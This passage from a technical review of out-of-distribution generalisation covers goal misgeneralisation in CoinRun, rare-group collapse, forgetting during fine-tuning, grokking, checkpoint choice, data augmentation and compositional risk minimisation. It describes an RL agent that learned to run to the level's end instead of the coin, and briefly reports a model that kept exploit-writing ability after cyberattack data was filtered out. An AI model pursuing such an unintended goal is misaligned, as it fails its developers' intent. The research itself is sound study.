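$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

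where $T_j$ is the operation in position $j$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The measure is zero when every operation is equally common in each position in training and testing. It is infinite if an operation appears somewhere in testing where it never appeared in training, for the same reason that importance weights are undefined there. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, including those that wrote out every step. Intermediate results therefore reduce the need for varied sequences but don't remove it.

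### A coin that was always at the end

Missing combinations can also determine what a system appears to aim for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end in all 100,000 training levels, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

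Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had varied in many ways, but the coin had always been at the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so success rates should be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In another version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding hazards.

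The system had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward, and they generalized differently across the gap although both had trained on the same levels. The reward estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chose actions had learned to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

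An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze showed a similar bias. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the agent's inductive bias.

When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent ran past it much less often in testing, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in the level even when its position in training varied only within the last 20%.

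But a little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept heading for the corner until that area was quite large. The two agents may have differed because of how well the old habit still worked. An agent that always runs right will miss many randomly placed coins, but one that heads for the corner will usually end up near the cheese while the area is small.

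## Does training for longer help or hurt outside the training distribution?

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, very long training did not help with uncovered inputs, but in a harder task it eventually enabled the model to solve almost all the covered ones. Other experiments have also had mixed results. Longer training tends to hurt when the extra epochs repeat a few rare examples many times, or when they overwrite something useful the model learned in pretraining. It makes little difference when a model already fits its data and the data contain nothing about the inputs in question. It can help, sometimes after a long delay, when the data support a general rule the network has not yet found.

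### Repeating the rare examples

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks (trained them further for a particular task) on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and tracked worst-group accuracy throughout. They compared ordinary training with balancing the classes by oversampling, reweighting or discarding examples. They deliberately skipped early stopping and continued until the training loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

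Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell steeply as training continued with oversampling or weighting, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse". It also appeared on CelebA with two other families of image network.

They believe the cause is overfitting to the rare group within the rare class. A class-balanced sampler draws each of CelebA's few images of blond men about 67 times in 20 epochs, and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. The network can lower its loss by memorising the faces of those blond men, which does not help it classify new ones.

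Balancing groups instead of classes does not avoid the problem. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues reported that oversampling and weighting by group also led to a steep fall on CelebA and CivilComments. The table shows how often per epoch a balanced sampler draws each example of the smallest group, along with Hill and colleagues' results.

| Dataset | Size of smallest group | Draws per epoch, classes balanced | Draws per epoch, groups balanced | Fall in worst-group accuracy, groups balanced |
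|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 2.2 | 21.4 | Mild, with weighting only |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 3.4 | 29.3 | Steep |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 12,731 | 4.4 | 5.3 | Steep |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 1.0 | 22.6 | With weighting only |

Repetition alone does not easily explain the collapses. With class balancing, each waterbird on land appeared about 215 times over the full runs of LaBonte and colleagues, compared with 67 times for each blond man and 88 times for each toxic comment. Yet Waterbirds was the only dataset without a collapse, even though its rare group is by far the smallest and should have been the easiest to memorise. Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. Hill and colleagues suggest that on MultiNLI the weights amplified noise in the rare groups, and toxicity labels are probably noisy too. A model would also return to the level of ordinary training as the effect of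 the weights fades, but this would not push it any lower.

Discarding examples avoids the repetition, and on CelebA it was the best of the methods, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. Balancing the classes this way removes only people who are not blond, among whom men and women are about equally common. All 1,387 blond men remain, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes this way hurt because it removed most of the scarce landbirds on water. When Hill and colleagues discarded images by group instead, this problem disappeared.

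LaBonte and colleagues also combined the two methods, discarding examples of the common class until it was two or three times as large as the rare one, then oversampling the rare class to match. On CivilComments, a ratio of three to one gave 77.6%, better than either method alone. Each toxic comment then counted three times as much as a harmless one, instead of nearly eight times. On Waterbirds, a ratio of two to one gave 81.1%, against 79.9% for oversampling alone. Weaker oversampling of the full dataset did less well because it left the classes partly unbalanced.

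Early stopping appears to prevent most of the collapse if developers choose the stopping point well. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier done well on CelebA with fixed group weights, but they had tuned both the penalty and the stopping time, so a developer who copies only the weights and trains to convergence may get none of the benefit.

Long training can harm rare classes even without oversampling. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified network whose features for each training example can take any value up to a size limit. A classifier's final layer has one list of coefficients per class. Fang, He and colleagues proved that once the common classes are sufficiently larger than the rare ones, the best solution gives all the rare classes the same list, so the model can no longer tell them apart. They then trained a real network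 on seven classes of 5,000 images each and three smaller classes, and the lists for the smaller classes merged when the ratio of class sizes was close to the predicted one. This result needs at least two rare classes, so it can't explain the fall on CelebA, which has only one.

### Losing what pretraining provided

A pretrained model may handle inputs that are missing from its fine-tuning dataset, as CLIP did with some of the unusual birds. Fine-tuning can gradually remove this ability, even if no training example is rare and the model keeps improving on its task.

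An early study of this is Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They tested image classifiers after every epoch on images from the training distribution and on images from a different one. One pair of test sets was CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection that other researchers had gathered by nearly the same procedure. For standard models, accuracy on the first predicts accuracy on the second very closely:

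$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx 0.83\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) - 0.47, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\alpha) = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual accuracy on the second set and this prediction. Suppose a model scores 92% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-10.1 halfway through fine-tuning. The formula predicts 82.6%, so its effective robustness is 2.4 points. If it finishes with 97% and 91.8%, the formula also predicts 91.8%, so its effective robustness is zero.

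Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness in all their pretrained models rose to a peak partway through fine-tuning and then declined. Networks without pretraining never had a significant amount. On two other sets of unusual images, the pretrained models still had some effective robustness at the end of fine-tuning. Models pretrained on larger and more varied data reached a higher peak.

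But accuracy on the unfamiliar images rose throughout, as in the invented example, so a developer who cared only about the number of correct answers would have been right to continue. The models lost their advantage over other models with the same in-distribution accuracy, a much milder loss than the collapse on CelebA.

Maintaining accuracy on the pretraining task did not preserve that advantage either. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness did not improve. Staying accurate on the pretraining task and handling unfamiliar versions of the new task are apparently different abilities.

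Some models lose accuracy outright. Hwang and Cheung (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, report that fine-tuning reduced robustness across pretrained models. After fine-tuning on small datasets, models pretrained on the largest collections, such as the two billion captioned images of LAION-2B, were less robust than models pretrained on less data. The loss was severe in CLIP models, where it grew with the amount of pretraining data, but not in the models tested that had been pretrained with ordinary labels. Methods designed to prevent forgetting helped somewhat.

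### Language models and a card game

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) follows language models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. The task is a card game in which the model gets four cards and has to combine their numbers into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. For example, the cards 1, 3, king and 6 have the solution $(10 \times 3) - (6 \div 1)$ under the training rule and $6 \times (13 - 1) \div 3$ under the test rule. Kings are worth 10 in every training example that includes one, so nothing in the training data shows the model that this value can change.

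The table shows some of the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning checkpoint | Accuracy, training rule | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| 900 | 47.9% | 12.0% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 18.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% |

Accuracy under the training rule more than tripled, while accuracy under the new rule fell by about a third. The decline is not smooth, and the scores are noisy. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/234, which suggests a test of 234 puzzles. If so, the fall from 19.7% to 12.8% is a difference of 16 puzzles, and each score has a standard error of over two points. Accuracy under the new rule averaged 16.6% over the first eight checkpoints and 14.4% over the last eight, so this run alone is weak evidence of a decline.

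Two other results are more convincing. In a separate run by Jin and colleagues, accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2% at checkpoint 100 to 4.7% at checkpoint 1,200, while accuracy under the training rule rose from 24.8% to 76.1%. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft by some of the same researchers, reports that the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model fell from a peak of 17.5% to 9.0%.

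Some fine-tuning was still necessary. The Llama model needed about 50 checkpoints to learn the answer format, and its accuracy under the new rule kept rising until around checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues attribute this later rise to better arithmetic. They suggest that training beyond that point mainly adapted the model to the rule it was trained on.

They found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned Qwen models on worked solutions to mathematical problems. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 59.7 to 62.5, while the average on six other tests fell from 55.3 to 51.1. For the three-billion-parameter model they also published results at several checkpoints:

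| Checkpoint | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Safety | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2 | 52.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 |
| 200 | 51.8 | 44.3 | 62.7 | 54.8 |
| 600 | 47.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 | 49.4 |
| 1,400 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 59.5 | 48.8 |
| 2,400 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 61.8 | 50.0 |

The model scored best on every test at checkpoint 0, before fine-tuning, so no score peaked during training. The four scores declined differently. Instruction-following got steadily worse, whereas most of the loss in knowledge had happened by checkpoint 200, and the safety score partly recovered. A developer who tracked only the safety score might have concluded that training beyond checkpoint 600 was harmless.

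Reinforcement learning can reverse some of the damage. It rewards the model for any formula that works instead of training it to copy one particular answer. Jin and colleagues used it to continue training from various checkpoints. From checkpoint 800 of the Qwen card-game run, it raised accuracy under the new rule from 14.1% to 19.7%, the same as the early peak, but from checkpoint 1,600 it lowered accuracy from 12.8% to 9.8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restored an ability the model had lost, and only if supervised fine-tuning had not gone on too long.

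Changing the fine-tuning itself may also help. In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues prevented the updates from altering the most important directions in the model's weight matrices. Accuracy under the new rule was higher than with normal fine-tuning at nine of twelve checkpoints and ended at 7.7% instead of 4.7%, while accuracy under the training rule was nearly the same. The gain was small and fell well short of preventing the decline.

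### Fresh examples from the same distribution

A model can memorise repeated examples, so one remedy is to supply new ones at every step. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, could do this because they generated their data by formula. They trained a transformer from scratch to continue a list of points on a curve, in the simplest case a straight line, $g(x) = a + bx$. The prompt contains up to 40 points on the line, and the model has to predict the height of the next one. Two points determine a line, so the prompt always contains enough information for a standard least-squares fit to get the answer exactly right.

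The coefficients $a$ and $b$ lay between −1 and 1 in training. The model trained on about 32 million prompts, with 64 freshly sampled at each of 500,000 steps. Its mean squared error was 0.000009 on new lines from the same range, 4.29 when the test coefficients ranged between −5 and 5, and 27.06 when they ranged between −10 and 10. Larger answers produce larger errors, but this explains only part of the increase. At the widest range, the error was 65% of what a model would get by always predicting zero.

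The error on familiar lines fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated within a narrow range. Naim and colleagues infer that longer training alone is unlikely to improve results on steeper lines. But they did not plot the error on steeper lines over time, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that this error stays flat.

Naim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the architecture. Before the model produces its answer, a normalisation step rescales its internal representation to a limited size. They prove that this step keeps the answer within some bound, whatever the input. More training could move the bound, but once the model predicts every familiar line correctly, moving it would barely reduce the training loss. Removing the normalisation and retraining from scratch did not solve the problem, so the bound is not the only cause. They also found that on unfamiliar lines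 the model tended to rely on only a few of the points in its prompt.

Changing the range of the training data made far more difference:

| Range of inputs and coefficients in training | Error, test coefficients up to 1 | Error, up to 5 | Error, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The architecture and number of steps were the same in each row. Wider training data reduced the error on steep lines by a factor of more than 16, but made predictions on shallow ones somewhat less precise. But widening the range to −100 to 100 raised the error above 2,000 even on the shallowest lines, perhaps because the training targets became too large and varied for the same procedure to work.

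### When very long training pays off

Grokking is sudden generalisation long after a network has fitted its training set. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of arithmetic results, such as division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. In one run, the network fitted the training entries within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the others right. Stopping when the validation score first levelled off would have produced a network that had only memorised its examples. But they had split the table at random, so the test entries came from the same distribution as the training entries. This kind of grokking therefore does not show that a network can generalise to cases its training data does not cover.

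Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that separately in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained transformers on invented facts and on questions that combine two facts. Composition questions chain the facts together. For example, if Anna's mother is Ruth and Ruth is a dentist, then Anna's mother is a dentist. Comparison questions might use two people's ages, so if Ruth is 61 and Carla is 58, then Ruth is older. The training data included every individual fact, but the researchers kept some facts out of all the two-fact training questions.

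For both kinds of question, the networks first memorised the training answers. Much later, they became almost perfect on new questions about facts that had appeared in other two-fact questions. On questions about the reserved facts, they eventually succeeded at comparison but kept failing at composition, however long training lasted.

The difference comes from where the network stores its facts. In a composition question, the lower layers work out that Anna's mother is Ruth, and the upper layers then look up Ruth's job. Each layer has its own parameters, so the upper layers need their own copy of the fact that Ruth is a dentist. They learn that copy only if training includes composition questions that use the fact in the second step, and there were no such questions for the reserved facts.

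In a comparison question, the lower layers look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only compare the two numbers. The network needs just one stored copy of each fact, which it learns from training on the individual facts. Once it has learned to compare ages, it can do so for people who have never appeared in a comparison.

Wang's team tested this explanation by making the lower and upper layers share parameters, so that a fact stored once was available at both steps. The modified networks did eventually generalise to the reserved facts in composition questions, though slowly. Longer training helped here because the architecture allowed the general solution to extend to those facts. Similarly, the models of Pruthi and colleagues could use an operation in a given position only after training on examples that had it there.

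Grokking is a poor reason to keep training a deployed classifier. The networks that showed it were small and learned tidy artificial rules from scratch, often training for many times as long as they needed to fit the data. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model on noisy labels for that long risks making it memorise the labels and lose pretrained abilities, and the model may still not learn a general rule.

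### Choosing a checkpoint

Early stopping means saving the model at intervals and keeping the checkpoint that does best on validation data. If those data come from the training distribution, the score measures performance only on the kinds of inputs the training data covers, so two checkpoints with the same score can behave quite differently on other inputs.

In the draft by Jin and colleagues, the loss under the new card rule reached its minimum after about 100 steps and then rose above its starting value, while the loss on new puzzles under the training rule kept falling. A developer watching only the training-rule loss would have seen no sign of overfitting and kept the last checkpoint. For the image classifiers of Andreassen and colleagues, keeping the last checkpoint would have given the best accuracy on unfamiliar images. Wang's networks were almost perfect on familiar kinds of composition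 and comparison questions, but only one of those two scores was close to the networks' performance on the reserved facts. A developer who selects a checkpoint by its in-distribution score may therefore pick the right one, but cannot tell from that score whether they have.

Average accuracy has a similar weakness even when every group is present. Hill and colleagues found that oversampling and weighting changed average accuracy only slightly during training, while worst-group accuracy changed a great deal. At each checkpoint, developers should record:

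- accuracy on each known group, together with the number of test examples in it;
- accuracy on several kinds of input from outside the training distribution, since the Qwen model's scores declined at different rates;
- the same scores for the model before fine-tuning, which may turn out to be the best checkpoint;
- the training loss, because memorisation and the fading of weights become more likely as it approaches zero.

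Without group labels, worst-class accuracy can stand in for worst-group accuracy. When LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose between class-balancing methods, it led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. However, they did not use it to decide when to stop training, and neither measure covers a group that is absent from the data.

The highest score in a noisy series tends to be partly luck. Suppose 16 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 15.5% on the card game under the new rule. If their errors were independent, the best score on a test of 234 puzzles would be around four percentage points too high on average. Testing every checkpoint on the same puzzles reduces this bias but does not remove it. Developers should therefore use one set of unfamiliar inputs to choose the checkpoint and another to estimate its accuracy.

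But stopping early lowers accuracy under the training rule. The Qwen checkpoint with the highest accuracy under the new rule solved only 20.1% of the puzzles under the training rule, compared with 67.5% at the end of training. Even that checkpoint solved only 19.7% of the puzzles under the new rule.

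## What can fill a gap, if weights and epochs cannot?

Stopping training early can preserve some of what pretraining taught a model about a missing kind of input, but it adds no new information. To do better, developers need either evidence about the missing inputs or an assumption that links them to inputs in the data. Labelled examples are the most direct evidence, and sometimes a few hundred are enough.

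### A few hundred sentences about word order

After training on MultiNLI, BERT tends to predict that "The actor saw the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer saw the actor". It has learned to predict entailment whenever the second sentence repeats the words of the first. MultiNLI contains hardly any counterexamples to this shortcut that could be reweighted.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used a rule to generate counterexamples in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They took sentences from MultiNLI, swapped the subject and the object, and labelled the result as not following from the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to a training set of 297,000 and tested BERT on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose this kind of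 shortcut.

With 101 added pairs, BERT got 53% of the subject-object swaps in HANS right, about the same as guessing. With 405 pairs, or 0.14% of the training set, it got all of them right. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

The improvement also spread to constructions missing from the added pairs. "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" does not imply "The doctors saw the manager", and accuracy on pairs like this rose from 41% to 89% with 1,215 added pairs. Min and colleagues infer that BERT had already learned to represent word order in pretraining, and learned from the new examples that the task depends on it. But accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, and adding passive examples instead of swaps gave 1%. BERT may not have represented passives well enough for a small number of examples to help.

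The content of the added pairs mattered more than their number. The extra pairs did not help when Min and colleagues shuffled the words at random and assigned random labels. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with images. They added a patch to one class of CIFAR-10 pictures so that a network learned to rely on it, then retrained the network with additional examples. Examples chosen to correct this reliance reduced it more than the same number of general examples did. However, the researchers knew in advance which error to correct, and they say their experiments offer no general way to discover unknown errors.

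### Edits teach the features they change

Developers can also ask people to edit existing examples. In counterfactual augmentation, an annotator changes as few words as possible to change the correct label. If a sentence says that two children are eating pizza, "the two children are eating" follows from it, but "the two children are drinking" does not. Training on this pair favors relying on the verb, which changes with the label, over the number of children, which stays the same.

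Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, measured this side effect on SNLI, a dataset similar to MultiNLI. Each training set had 1,400 sentence pairs. In the edited sets, half the pairs were originals and half were edited versions of them, all with the same kind of edit.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on word replacements | On insertions | On changed quantities | On negations |
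|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Half edited by replacing words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Half edited by inserting words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on either kind of edit improved results on test examples edited the same way and worsened them on the other three kinds. Joshi and He reproduce the effect in a linear model, where a useful feature that nobody edits looks just like a spurious one. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, the edits leave the model further from the ideal rule than no edits would.

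Mixing different kinds of edit works better. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs but included more kinds of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Adding more edited pairs was less reliable. Beyond about 2,000 pairs, adding ordinary examples helped more than adding edited ones, and in a yes-or-no question task, more edited data lowered the score on a different dataset. Joshi and He suspect the model overfitted to the few kinds of edit that annotators used.

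The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. In SNLI, a word such as "not" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction. This association was stronger in the edited pairs, probably because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained with edited data scored 55.7%, while those trained without it scored 63.3%.

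### When a new source becomes a clue

Data from a new source can do similar harm. Suppose a hospital has too few X-rays of enlarged hearts and gets more from a clinic that treats mainly heart patients. Any trace the clinic's equipment leaves in the images will then predict an enlarged heart in the combined data, even if every label is correct.

Zhang and colleagues built an extreme case of this problem from real chest X-rays. They selected images so that every enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy one from back to front. A network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but only about 40% when the researchers reversed it. Few real collections are this one-sided, but the example shows why the source of new data matters. The clinic's X-rays would be much safer to add if they also included healthy patients.

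### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Other edits leave the label unchanged. For instance, Roder and Schweighofer pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that the background no longer predicted the label. But photographs may contain several shortcuts, and the edits may remove only some of them. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out the consequences for linear models.

Suppose most waterbird photographs show water at dawn, so a classifier uses the background and the light as well as the bird. The bird has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and the light 1. Each feature adds its strength to the score if it points to the correct label and subtracts it otherwise. The classifier is right if the score is positive. Editing a feature at random throughout the training set reduces its strength to zero.

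| Photograph | No edits | Light edited | Light and background edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual light | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Usual background, unusual light | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Unusual background, usual light | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Unusual background, unusual light | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Editing only the light makes the classifier fail on photographs with an unusual background and the usual light, because the light no longer offsets the misleading background. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts, although accuracy on individual groups can. Experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern on synthetic and real images. A developer who fixes one shortcut should therefore retest all the groups, including those the model used to get right.

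The edits can also be wrong. Developers increasingly use image generators to make them and a second model to check that the label still applies. If the checker misses an error, the training set may contain a picture labelled "waterbird" in which the generator has turned the gull into a crow. Let $p$ be the probability that the bird in a training image matches its label, and let $R$ be the summed strength of the shortcuts that the edits do not cover, measured in log-odds. All groups remain correct as long as the share of wrongly accepted edits is below

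$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}}.$$

If $p$ is 95% and the edits cover every shortcut, the limit is 50%. If they miss one shortcut that predicts the label 90% of the time, the limit falls to 5.6%.

The limit can disappear when the uncovered shortcut predicts the label perfectly. In Alavi's simulation, a single wrongly accepted edit among 1,000 training points drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Suppose every waterbird in the training set was photographed at dawn and every landbird at noon, and the wrong edit adds a crow at dawn labelled "waterbird". That crow looks the same as a real landbird at dawn, so a model that fits the mistake must misclassify the real one. One correctly labelled landbird at dawn in the training set would have kept some of the model's weight on the bird. Regularisation also helped in the simulation.

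Alavi's method looks for shortcuts in a model's mistakes and edits them out. With generated edits, it did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but less well than exact edits, such as pasting a bird onto a known background.

### What broad pretraining can cover

A model may need few new examples if it encountered the missing kind of input in pretraining. Joshi and He fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more data, on ordinary SNLI pairs. On MultiNLI, which neither had trained on, BERT scored 59.7% and RoBERTa 73.8%. With edited pairs, BERT's score barely changed and RoBERTa's fell to 70.0%. RoBERTa apparently learned more from the variety in ordinary examples than from the edits.

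But even the largest datasets have gaps because, as Uselis and colleagues point out, the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of attributes. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues created a gap deliberately by removing drawings, paintings and other renditions from a web-scale collection, then training CLIP models on the remaining photographs. These models did much worse on renditions, so a good part of CLIP's success with unusual styles seems to come from training on them.

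Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, got a very different result when it tried to create a gap in a language model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. Moonshot's test requires a model to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
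| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model kept about 48 points of the 57-point improvement over its predecessor, K3.

The training details suggest several reasons. According to Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company removed security-related data from two later stages, mid-training (additional training on selected text) and reinforcement learning. K3 may already have learned about software flaws in its original pretraining, and the filter may have missed some relevant material.

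A third possibility is that ordinary programming teaches many of the skills the test requires. The model receives a program's source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. To do that, it must read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles memory, and try things until one works. A model can practise all of this by fixing ordinary bugs, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks.

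The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that a missing topic is not always a coverage gap. Moonshot removed a subject, but many of the skills needed for it were still in the rest of the data. Chang's random tables are the opposite case, because nothing in the remaining entries reveals a withheld one. Most real gaps probably fall between these two cases, so developers have to test the model on the missing inputs to learn how much related material has helped.

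### Unlabelled photographs from deployment

Once a classifier is in use, unlabelled examples of the missing inputs are often easy to collect. *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use them when the labelled data lack some groups.

Suppose the labelled Waterbirds data lacks only waterbirds on land. Every labelled photograph with a land background then shows a landbird, and a network can classify all of these correctly without using any information about the bird. Training the network to discard all information about the background would also require it to discard some information about the bird, because the kind of bird helps to predict the background in the labelled data.

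Kehrenberg and colleagues avoid this conflict by comparing the labelled photographs with unlabelled ones from deployment. They train three parts together:

- An encoder turns each photograph into a list of numbers.
- A classifier predicts the kind of bird from that list, using the labelled photographs.
- A discriminator receives small sets of these lists, called bags, and tries to tell whether each bag came from the labelled data or from deployment.

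The encoder is trained to help the classifier and to make the discriminator fail. Only bags from deployment include waterbirds on land, so if the lists contain both the bird and the background, the discriminator can use this combination to tell the bags apart. The encoder can remove this difference by dropping the background. Dropping the bird would also remove it, but the classifier could then not tell a landbird on water from a waterbird on water.

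The bags have to contain the groups in balanced proportions. If landbirds made up 90% of the deployment photographs and half of each labelled bag, the discriminator could tell the bags apart by counting landbirds, and the encoder would learn to discard information about the bird. Balancing the labelled bags is easy, but the deployment photographs have no labels, so Kehrenberg and colleagues first estimate their groups by clustering. The clusters contain mistakes, but the method still outperformed the alternatives they tested, even when they did not balance the deployment bags.

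The method needs labelled data from at least one of the two unusual groups. If both are missing, as in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment, an encoder that keeps only the background fits the labels and confuses the discriminator just as well as one that keeps only the bird. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this extreme case cannot be solved without further sources of data. It is the same two-rule problem as in the proof by Ben-David and colleagues.

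Unlabelled photographs can still show where the two rules disagree. In 2022, Lee, Yao and Finn proposed training one network with several output layers. Each output has to fit the labelled data, but on the unlabelled photographs, the outputs should be as statistically independent as possible. On Waterbirds, one output might depend on the bird and another on the background. The developer then labels a few photographs on which the outputs disagree and keeps the output that classifies them correctly.

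If one of two outputs is always right, a single correct label is enough to choose between them. If a tenth of the new labels are wrong, the majority of five labels will favor the wrong output less than 1% of the time. Choosing between two learned rules takes far fewer labels than training a network to find one. However, it is possible that none of the outputs has learned the intended rule. For example, one might rely on the background and another on the lighting. The new labels should then show that neither is reliable.

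### Assuming that attributes add up

Developers can also build an assumption about missing combinations into the model itself. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that each attribute makes a separate contribution to how an image looks. For a bird $y$ and a background $a$, the probability of an image $x$ is

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\, \exp\big(-E_1(x, y) - E_2(x, a)\big).$$

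The energy $E_1$ is low when the image fits the kind of bird, and $E_2$ is low when it fits the background. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

If only the waterbirds on land are missing, the other three groups determine their total energy $E$, the sum of the two terms:

$$E(\text{waterbird, land}) = E(\text{waterbird, water}) - E(\text{landbird, water}) + E(\text{landbird, land}).$$

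The arithmetic is the same as for the red triangle, except that the contributions add up in the logarithm of a probability instead of in a network's features. The images in a group can therefore vary widely, as real photographs do.

In compositional risk minimisation (CRM), developers first train a network to predict the bird and the background together, with a separate energy for each and an adjustable offset for each group in the training data. They then add the missing group to the possible answers. This group had no offset in training, so they calculate one by averaging over the training images. They also treat all groups as equally likely, unless they know how common each will be in use. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced the calculated offsets with those from training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 55.7%.

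To test the method, they removed one group at a time from the training and validation data and averaged the worst-group accuracies. The last column gives the result for group DRO when no group was missing.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CRM | Group DRO, all groups present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 91.0% |
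| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

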